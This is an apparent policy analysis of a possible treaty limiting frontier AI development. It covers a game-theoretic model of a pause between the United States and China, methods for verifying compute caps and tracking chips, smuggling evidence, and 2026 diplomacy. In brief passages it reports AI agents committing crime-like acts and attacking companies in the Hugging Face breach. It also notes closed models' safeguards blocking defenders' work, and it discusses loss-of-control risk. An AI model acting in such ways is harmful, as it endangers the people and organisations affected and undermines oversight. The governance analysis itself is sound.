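| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Chemicals that deplete the ozone layer | Officials could track production and trade, and scientists could measure the gases in the air | Protection of the ozone layer and continued trade with other members |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Training, AI chips and research | Large data centres are hard to hide; small clusters and research are not | Lower risk of catastrophe and access to chips |

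Nuclear arms control is the closer precedent for a treaty between rivals who distrust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union limited things they could count, and each gained because its rival accepted the same limit. Governments also believed the danger was real before they accepted inspectors. Leaders have not yet had a scare over AI on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of that crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher.

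The Montreal Protocol is more encouraging, as nearly every country joined and none has withdrawn. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when their terms make it worthwhile for each member to join and comply. The draft treaty's rules on chip sales follow the same logic. But a country that secretly built superintelligence might gain power over everyone else, whereas secretly making ozone-depleting chemicals brought in only some money. Industry could also replace the banned chemicals, while a government that wants superintelligence for its military power has no harmless substitute.

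The timing would also have to differ. Governments first agreed to study the ozone problem and adopted binding limits two years later. Finke argues that AI moves too fast for that order, and that a treaty should impose limits first and settle the conditions for ending them later.

Arms control has often failed because states withdrew from treaties or stopped taking part in them. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. Russia suspended its participation in New START, a successor to START I, before the treaty expired. In each case, the state decided that complying with the treaty would harm its security, and parties to an AI treaty would face the same pressure.

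### The argument that restraint hands China the lead

Many opponents of restraint believe that a lead in AI will be decisive, that China will not stop, and that nobody would detect it cheating on a treaty. If all three are true, a country that holds back gives the lead to its rival.

Governments may disagree about how much a lead is worth. JPMorganChase describes the American strategy as a bet that the most capable models will bring an unassailable advantage. China is betting more on wide adoption, cheap open models and the use of AI in physical systems. Brookings, a Washington think tank, also finds that China is taking a different approach, though some Chinese companies also talk of building general AI. If China's bet is right, a few months' lead at the frontier matters less than Washington thinks. That argument is weak coming from supporters of the treaty, because they expect superintelligence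 to be more powerful than anything before it. Alex Sobel gives a better one, that even the country that built a superintelligence couldn't control it, though this will persuade only governments that share the supporters' view of the danger.

The claim that China will not stop is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and they rely on leaders changing their minds. China might lose less from a halt at the frontier because it emphasizes adoption and could keep deploying existing models. But a freeze would hold China in second place, and an equal vote on the council may not be enough compensation.

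Each side can also point to the other's conduct. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how American policy came to centre on restricting China's supply of chips. It quotes an Axios report that every move by President Biden's team "was calculated to keep China from beating us". An official in Beijing could cite that as evidence that the United States would never stop. Anthropic argues nearly the opposite, that cooperation with China on safety is most likely if the United States first secures its lead through tighter export controls.

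If China did continue while the United States paused alone, Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. *America First* questions the usual assumption that China would overtake the United States, because it regards the United States as the only country able to produce a frontier model.

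The argument for a longer pause is that slowing American models would also slow Chinese companies, if those companies stay close by learning from American models. Anthropic attributes the Chinese companies' progress to talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation of American models. Hardware might also hold them back. The Decoder reports an estimate, cited by Anthropic, that the total computing capacity of Huawei's chips would reach only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026.

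In economist Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. Copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and calculated how much copying would reconcile them, so the 81% isn't evidence that copying is that important.

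Some evidence also suggests that Chinese companies do much of the work themselves. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan describes efficiency research as much more central to Chinese laboratories than to American ones, largely because the Chinese laboratories lack chips. Distillation is one of several methods. In an older forecast, the AI Futures Project said China could catch up with far less total computing power if it concentrated its chips in one project better than the United States did. It is therefore plausible that slowing American companies slows their followers, but the size of the effect is unknown.

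Inspection could answer the part of the argument about cheating, and large data centres are much easier to find than small clusters or secret research. Detection may not need to be perfect, since a modest chance of being caught can deter a government that has enough to lose. However, Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security.

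The opponents are partly right about a country that acts alone. Gan modeled rules like those proposed for American companies, assuming that a rival country kept racing. When both countries race at full speed, the model gives an 80% chance of catastrophe. A monthly limit on the leader's risk raises this to 97%, and a delay before companies may use new AI models for research raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader late in the race, when systems are very dangerous and its rival can catch up. Allocating 5% of the leader's compute to capability research and 25% to safety lowers the chance to 41%.

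A 12-month pause with safety research leaves a 29% chance of catastrophe if the leader pauses alone and 27% if both countries pause. But a joint pause can last longer, and extending it to 24 months lowers the chance to 7%. These figures assume that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them builds AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. If the slower country carries on after that, even the 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

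### How long a pause between rivals could last

Gan also asks when two rivals would keep to a pause voluntarily. In the base case, the countries agree to stop improving their models for 36 months while continuing safety research. Either could secretly resume and gain the advantage, but if the other found out in time, it would resume too and the race would restart.

For the pause to hold, monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating and cheap enough that both countries would rather pay for it than race. Deterring cheating gets harder as chips accumulate during the pause. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, each country has 16 times as much after two years. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to match the leader's frozen model, but one that waits two years needs only 5.74 months, even though the gap between the models hasn't changed. The leader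 then has less than half as long to notice and respond, so it needs more intensive monitoring.

In symbols, let *C* be the value to a country of a pause that both sides keep, *R* the value of an open race, and *T* the value of cheating without being caught in time. Let *w* be the number of months the other side has to respond. Monitoring of intensity *m* would produce *m* discoveries a month on average, and each unit of intensity costs the country *k*. The chance of catching a cheat in time is then 1 − e^(−*mw*). Honouring the pause is at least as good as cheating if:

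*C* ≥ e^(−*mw*) × *T* + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × *R*

This sets the least monitoring that will deter a cheat. A country will also pay for monitoring only if *C* − *k* × *m* is at least *R*, which sets the most it will accept. Both conditions can hold only if:

ln((*T* − *R*) ÷ (*C* − *R*)) ÷ *w* ≤ (*C* − *R*) ÷ *k*

The left side grows as *w* shrinks, while the right side stays the same. In the base case, *C* is 2.5, *T* is 3.2, *R* is 1.0 and *k* is 27, so each country needs at least 6.89 months to respond. After 18.9 months, the follower's catch-up time falls below that minimum, and from then on the drawbacks of monitoring would outweigh the benefits of the pause.

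If both countries also carry out the same safety research and verify it, the pause becomes safer and *C* rises to about 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so 5.44 months of response time is enough and the pause can hold until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring lowers the requirement to 3.45 months and extends the pause to month 31.8. After that, too little of the 36 months remains for a cheat to catch up before the pause ends, so the model no longer applies, but this doesn't mean that cooperation breaks down.

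| Case | Catch-up time needed for the pause to hold | Last month in which it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Matched safety research | 5.44 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | 31.8, when the model stops applying |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | Never holds |
| Leader takes two months to restart | 8.89 months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.89 months | 10.9 |
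| Follower has as much computing power as the leader and doesn't copy | 6.89 months | Never holds |

These dates depend on numbers that Gan chose. In the model, a government values survival at 1 and control over the future at an additional 4, and it expects to get half of that control in an open race. It puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if both countries pause and 40% if both race. Gan says no evidence guides the numbers for survival and control. The base case also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time shrank as well, the pause could last only 12.4 months.

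If both governments instead believed the much higher risks in Gan's other simulations, the pause could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, a race would be so deadly that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter its rival.

In the model, a treaty remains risky even with enough monitoring to deter cheating. At the start of the base case, the cheapest monitoring that would do so has only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. That makes cheating no better than cooperating on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed in about two cases out of three. Inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm, and the cost of monitoring doesn't include secrets lost to them. Even when all the conditions hold, a race remains a stable outcome, because neither side gains by pausing alone if it expects the other to race.

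The gradual loss of response time is a more dependable result than any of the dates, because it follows from the growth in computing power. It is a problem for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which includes a five-year pause, and a bigger one for the draft treaty, which might have to last for decades. But a treaty can also limit the supply of chips. Scher and colleagues would let the council restrict annual production to replacements and modest growth. In Gan's model, if computing power stopped growing altogether, a cheat would need as long to catch up in the fifth year as on the first day.

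## Checking that states comply

A government that limits its own AI development under a treaty needs to know that its rival is doing the same. *Verification* is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break the agreement must be supervised, and they divide verification into three tasks.

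| Task | What success means | Main methods | Last resort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep monitored chips within the rules | No monitored site breaks the agreement | Inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, rerunning declared work, controls built into chips | Cut the site's power |
| Bring new chips under monitoring | Every new chip the agreement covers goes to a monitored site | Tracking from the factory, control of transfers | Halt production |
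| Find existing chips that owners did not declare | No site above the limit remains unknown | Satellite images, electricity and ownership records, whistleblowers | None |

The last column explains much of the difference in difficulty. Officials can still shut down a known data centre or factory if clever methods fail there, but not a site they haven't found. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as caps get lower. Yet the eight proposals they compared focus mostly on chips already under supervision.

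### Watching chips in declared sites

The first step is to gather chips into a limited number of monitored buildings. Inspectors count the chips as they arrive, and tamper-evident cameras show whether anyone moves or rewires them between visits. Meters on the power and network cables record how heavily the chips are used and how much data they exchange.

Signals such as power use and network traffic can help distinguish AI training from other work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that used them to identify training with 95% accuracy, but the operators in those tests were cooperating, and a rival's might not. Even 95% accuracy would leave inspectors with many false alarms if large training runs were rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were training runs and the software were right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs. Inspectors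 would need another way to tell which of the flagged jobs were training runs.

Inspectors could rerun some of the work. During training, the developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals, along with a record of the data used between them. An inspector would pick some intervals at random, repeat the training on a computer both sides trusted, and see whether the results matched. If the developer had falsified a tenth of the intervals, checking 30 of them would expose at least one false record about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). Repeating a small sample takes far less computing than repeating the whole run, but it only confirms the work that the developer declared. Inspectors would still need the meters to show that the chips had no spare capacity for other work.

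If doubts remained, inspectors could have the chips switched off and keep checking that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think this task is manageable even under a low cap, although the cost would rise with the number of supervised sites. They assume that whoever runs the system can enforce it, and they don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre could report a violation but couldn't cut the power without China's consent.

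### What works now and what is still research

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, so they may miss secret work that is further ahead.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Site inspections, rough power monitoring, cloud companies' billing records, analysis of trade data |
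| Needs engineering but no basic research | Software that checks a chip's location, a register of chips, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Secure counters of a chip's operations, proof that a training run was as declared, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only after several governments have approved it |

A chip's location can be checked by timing its replies, because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, it can't be more than 600 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A few dozen servers could cover the world, at an estimated cost of less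 than $1 million over several years.

Counting a chip's operations is harder. The H100 already has counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, and a treaty would need counters that a hostile owner couldn't falsify. Even if a government laboratory could defeat the chip's protections, it would be enough for the attack to leave traces that an inspector could find later, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use.

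The study cites an estimate that such controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work had started when the study appeared, they would be in wide use between about late 2031 and 2034. The study gives estimates from about 2032 to 2036 for when chip-making could become too dispersed for a few governments to impose such designs. Even the slower schedule might therefore finish in time, but a delay of a few years could make it too late.

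Experts disagree about whether these controls could work between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The board, whose members advise independently of the UN, suggests starting with simpler methods, such as reports from developers and records that are hard to falsify. Governments could also fit tamper-detecting meters to existing chips.

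A treaty signed in the next few years would therefore depend on people inspecting buildings in person. Nuclear treaties have relied on such visits for decades, but the visits are labour-intensive and an inspector can't watch every site at once. Automation would help mainly by making inspections cheaper, which in Gan's model lets a pause between rivals last longer.

### Tracking new chips from the factory

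New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of plants could therefore record nearly every advanced AI chip as it is made.

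They would then follow each chip through testing, packaging and installation. Suppose a packaging plant ships 500,000 chips in a year and monitored data centres receive 498,000. The missing 2,000 are only 0.4% of the total, but they could perform 10^24 operations in less than six days. Inspectors could also compare the number of finished chips with deliveries of memory, which would make it harder for a plant to understate its output.

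Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts of uranium and plutonium. But those materials are radioactive, so detectors can pick them up at a border, while an AI chip looks much like any other electronics. The accounts for chips would have to be more complete because a missing chip would be harder to find later.

If tracking failed, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex. That could change if a dangerous model needed only simpler chips. Even then, they expect a secret factory to be easier to find than a secret data centre containing its chips.

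### What chip smuggling shows about tracking

Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China without such tracking of chips after they leave the factory. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) finds evidence in indictments and press investigations that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, its median estimate of the total is higher, at 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total compute.

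Other evidence also suggests large-scale smuggling. In a 2025 report, the Washington think tank CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares customs records for 2024 and 2025, in which China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap of more than $3 billion is hard to explain that way.

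*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a 2025 assessment that chip diversion was relatively small. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate.

Nvidia long denied that smugglers were getting its best chips into China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, reversed that position before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, when he said he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He thought the diversion happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer manufacturers, and said the company had obeyed the export rules. A Justice Department official told Newsweek the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

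Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, show how little a seller may know about where its chips go and how they are used. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A treaty inspector would need a right of entry, which Nvidia evidently lacked as a supplier.

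Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the programme as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

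Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. This is enough to show that tracking can work commercially, but it is only a small part of the world's stock. The system also depends on cooperation, and Huang conceded that some customers and countries might not accept it.

Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips would pass a location check. Under one remedy described by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notice before giving the developer access.

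Fewer chips would probably escape a treaty than escape export controls. China has little reason to help enforce American restrictions, but under a treaty it would have promised to police its own companies. That advantage would disappear if the Chinese government wanted to cheat. When the treaty took effect, owners of chips that had already been smuggled might not declare them for fear of punishment. An amnesty would encourage honest declarations, though American politicians might find it hard to accept.

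### Finding chips that nobody declared

If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search for undeclared ones only once, when the treaty began. But the existing stock is already large. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide:

- Epoch AI had identified the facilities that hold 15% of them, or about 3 million.
- It had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them.
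- Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

These figures are in H100-equivalents, so they don't match the number of physical chips. For example, Epoch AI's *FAQ* counts one TPUv7, a competing chip, as about 2.3 Nvidia H100s.

The 15% understates what governments could find. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and used public sources, such as building permits, company documents and satellite images. A government could demand sales records, question suppliers and use its intelligence services. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, so the largest hidden cluster could contain roughly that many at most.

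Knowing who owns a chip is also less useful than knowing where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, and most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. The count is also rough. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records an April 2026 correction of an error that had added about 1 million H100-equivalents to the "other" category, enough to fill 100 data centres with 10,000 H100s each.

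The figure for China may leave out smuggled chips. According to Epoch AI's smuggling report, there is evidence that roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China, about a quarter of the number it made or acquired legally. That implies about 1.2 million made or acquired legally, close to the 1.12 million in the count. If the count does omit smuggled chips, adding the median estimate of 660,000 brings China's total to almost 1.8 million, about 37% of it smuggled. Plan A would leave at most 1.5% outside audited sites.

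### Why small sites are hard to detect

Satellites detect data centres largely by their cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents must remove about 10 megawatts of it. That takes cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital, hotel or supermarket, and a site with 100 needs only ordinary air-conditioning units.

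Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10-megawatt limit on a single test of software that searches satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are too few to establish exactly where detection fails, and intelligence agencies may do better. Inspectors couldn't confidently rule out that a government was concealing a site as large as 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

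Electricity records are similarly weak at identifying smaller data centres. Researchers have estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, though that is probably an undercount. Inspectors could visit that many, since nuclear inspectors already cover a similar number of sites. But between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than a tenth of a megawatt, and millions of other businesses in the United States alone use similar amounts of power.

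Workers who buy, install or maintain the chips could report an illegal site that satellites miss, if the treaty protected them. Several weak detection methods can also be strong in combination. Suppose satellite images would reveal a particular site 30% of the time, ownership records 40% and whistleblowers 20%. If the methods were independent, at least one would succeed about 66% of the time. But a smaller site employs fewer people and leaves fewer records, so all three chances fall together.

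### What the detection limit means for a low cap

The danger from a missed site depends on how quickly it could exceed the cap. At 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, a site with 10,000 chips would reach the draft treaty's cap in:

10^24 ÷ (10,000 × 10^15) = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

The table uses the same speed for other sites and includes the much higher cap that Aguirre and Miotti propose.

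| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | 116 days | 317 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 2.8 hours | 116 days |

Satellites could therefore help a great deal in enforcing a cap of 10^27 FLOP, but they can't enforce one of 10^24. A site just too small for them to detect could perform about 3×10^26 operations in a year, so that is roughly the lowest cap they could enforce alone over that period. That limit is slightly below the training compute of Grok 4 and about 300 times the draft treaty's cap. To be sure nobody exceeded 10^24 FLOP within a year, inspectors would have to find every group of more than about 32 chips.

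The main practical objection to a low cap is that violations would be hard to detect. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s per unmonitored group would make sense if inspectors could enforce it, but they would depend almost entirely on honest declarations, ownership records and informants to find larger groups of chips. A government that distrusted its rival's declarations might reasonably doubt that it could detect a violation in time.

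Supporters can reply that breaking the cap would not immediately produce a dangerous model. With today's methods, a hidden site of 10,000 chips would need about 19 months to match Grok 4's training compute, which would give informants time to come forward. They would have less time as training methods improved. If methods became ten times as efficient in a year, a run started at the end of that year could match Grok 4 in about two months. More efficient chips would also let a site do more work without producing more heat.

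A high cap is easier to check but permits more dangerous models. Governments could set a low legal cap while admitting that they could reliably detect only much larger violations. The low cap would still restrain companies that feared prosecution, but it would give each government less assurance about a rival state's secret project.

### Secrecy, military sites and sovereignty

The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns of a "transparency-security tradeoff", because disclosing even a data centre's location or capacity could expose other strategic information. Companies would also worry that inspectors might steal their methods or model weights for a competitor.

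Military sites are the hardest to check. An army might refuse to let foreign inspectors into a data centre that it uses for codebreaking or planning operations, and revealing the building's address could make it a target. But exempting military sites would leave a large gap. If China exempted 5% of the 1.12 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's count, the 56,000 exempted could reach 10^24 FLOP in about five hours.

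The board describes several partial solutions. Meters could record how much energy chips used and how they communicated, without revealing what they were calculating. That would protect secrets, but inspectors would not know exactly what a military computer was doing. In *confidential computing*, security features in the chip let two parties run a program they have both reviewed without seeing each other's data. A developer could use it to have a model tested without handing over the weights, though the board doubts these features would withstand every kind of attack by a state.

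Rivals could also jointly build and guard neutral data centres, where sensitive checks could take place. But neither government would want to run its most secret military work in a building its rival helped construct, so each would still have to persuade the other that no illegal training was happening at home.

A different objection to off-switches is that they would let outsiders disable computers that a country depends on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of member states and cannot remotely shut down their nuclear plants. Countries that import chips would be especially wary of switches controlled by the United States. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone used a switch would reduce that fear, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

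A repressive government could also use a chip register to find researchers or companies it disliked, and a low cap would put many more of them on the register. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may limit verification before the technology does.

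## Talks between governments in 2026

As of December 5, 2026, no two governments had agreed to cap training compute, block models that fail a test, or admit foreign inspectors to their data centres. Leaders did discuss the dangers of advanced AI several times that year, and the United States and China agreed to set up a formal channel for warning each other about incidents.

Officials and journalists use the word "agreement" for results that differ greatly in force:

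- A *statement of concern* describes a danger but promises nothing, so no government can break it.
- A *channel for talks* commits governments to meet or exchange information, but not to change how anyone develops AI.
- A *political commitment* is a promise about conduct without legal force. A government that breaks it loses trust but faces no legal penalty.
- A *binding treaty* creates legal duties and can add inspections and penalties.

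| Event in 2026 | What governments produced | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing summit, May | A promise to hold talks on AI | Channel for talks |
| Declaration by 22 countries, September 21 | A text holding that AI must stay under human control | Statement of concern |
| UN Security Council meeting, September 23 | Speeches | Statement of concern |
| Washington summit, September 23–25 | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | Channel for talks |
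| Shenzhen meeting, November 19 | A spoken understanding on military AI | Political commitment at most |

None of these events produced a binding treaty. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit how capable a model may be.

### Trump's speech and the UN panel's warning

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. The panel can advise governments but not bind them. It is separate from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which studied verification. According to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), the panel warned on September 21 that current safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face breach. Finland and Norway led the 22-country declaration the same day. On September 22, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing"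 of AI.

That day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any global attempt to regulate AI. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the country was leading China "by a lot" and that he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Two days later he posted, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice).

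Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, told the Security Council that AI agents had done things that "would be crimes if committed by a human". Prosecutors need a person or company to charge, so they would have to show that somebody at the agents' company was criminally responsible for what the agents did.

### Four requests to the Security Council

France held the UN Security Council's presidency in September and convened the meeting on the 23rd. Stanciuc (2026) describes it in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio spoke alongside the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

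Amodei proposed that governments proceed in steps, starting with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify one another's commitments, and after that a global alert system. He also wanted common standards for testing models and for dealing with misuse and loss of control. The ban would change little in law, because the Biological Weapons Convention already bans the weapons themselves. But that convention has no inspectors, so verification would be a real advance.

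Altman asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reports, and secure channels for governments and companies to share them, but these measures would not necessarily let anyone stop a model.

Delangue was more worried that a few companies and countries would control AI. His evidence came from the July breach, as Roytburg (2026) recounts in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. When Hugging Face's team tried to defend itself with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open model from China. A rule restricting powerful open models could have taken away the defenders' best tool. But the attackers were also AI models, and one example doesn't show whether open models generally help defenders more than attackers.

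Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI. Of the four requests, only this one would clearly let someone other than the developer stop development, and a country could introduce licensing through its own law. None of the four requests is reported to have included a compute cap.

Bengio also rejected the companies' argument that competition keeps them from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said. Altman partly agreed, telling the Council that OpenAI had slowed down alone before and would do so again. Amodei made a similar promise but said the risks were bigger than any one company. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week or so since their chiefs first called for pacing.

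### Where the governments stood

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the company leaders that governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he wanted a single set of global standards. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that the world must regulate AI as it had regulated the atom. That precedent suggests regulation could be slow, because governments did not open the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature until 23 years after the first atomic bombs.

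Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He offered allies a share in the technology's benefits instead. He objected to global governance itself, so a better draft treaty would not have resolved his objection.

China's position is less clear. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China called for shared global governance at the meeting. But its ambassador, Fu Cong, emphasized access. He said countries should be free to choose their own AI technology, urged them to promote open-source models, and warned against powers seeking "digital hegemony". His position fits poorly with the draft treaty's inspections and limits on chip sales.

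In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg describes it as an offer to share AI with the developing world. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Many countries without frontier developers may share that fear, and a compute cap agreed between the United States and China would do little to ease it.

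Trump claimed on September 24 that China, like him, wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Hours later, President Xi Jinping, standing beside him, said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Neither remark committed China to a limit, but other governments could cite Xi's if China later refuses to discuss one.

The European Union relies mainly on its own AI Act, which binds companies that do business in the EU but not the American or Chinese governments. Barrot spoke for France, and other European leaders also pressed for stronger controls that week, but none of this was an EU offer to accept a compute cap or foreign inspectors.

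### What smaller powers could do first

Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the speeches but said that the urgency "requires practical solutions". He wanted every country to adopt four measures immediately:

- licences that a company must obtain both before developing a system and before releasing it
- liability for companies, and criminal liability for executives, when systems cause significant harm
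- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself
- exclusion from the national market for companies that can't meet basic safety requirements

A country can do all of this without waiting for a treaty. Market exclusion is the most useful measure for countries that host no frontier developer, including many that might sign a declaration on human control. In a hypothetical case, a developer earns 1% of its revenue in one such country and 15% in a group of 22. It might ignore the single country's demands, but losing the whole group would be expensive.

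Even a large group of countries passing such laws would have limited power over development, because a company could withdraw its product from their markets and keep training in Texas. Those countries would then lose the product but remain exposed to accidents elsewhere, as Australia was in the Medicare breach. Their best argument for acting first is probably that the United States and China could later join common rules that had already been tested.

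### The Washington summit and the incident channel

After Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two leaders signed nothing on guardrails (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026).

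Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held that first dialogue in New York shortly before Xi's state visit in September. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. At the summit, the two governments endorsed a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that there were no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

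Both governments put these results in writing, in almost the same words, but they differ on the name. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and adds that the leaders had agreed to use that term instead of AI. China's list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), still calls it an "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI, including today's chatbots. If negotiators ever discussed a ban on superintelligence, they would first have to establish that they were not using the word in the White House's sense.

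Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A Chinese agent that broke into an American power company would presumably qualify as an incident. The Hugging Face breach is less clear, because an American company's models attacked other companies but posed no known threat to China. The Medicare breach would probably fall outside a channel between two countries, because the victim was a third country.

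A government also can't report incidents it doesn't know about, so the channel would work much better if domestic law required companies to report incidents quickly, as the FRONTIER Act would. Even then, a government might withhold a report that would reveal how capable its country's models had become.

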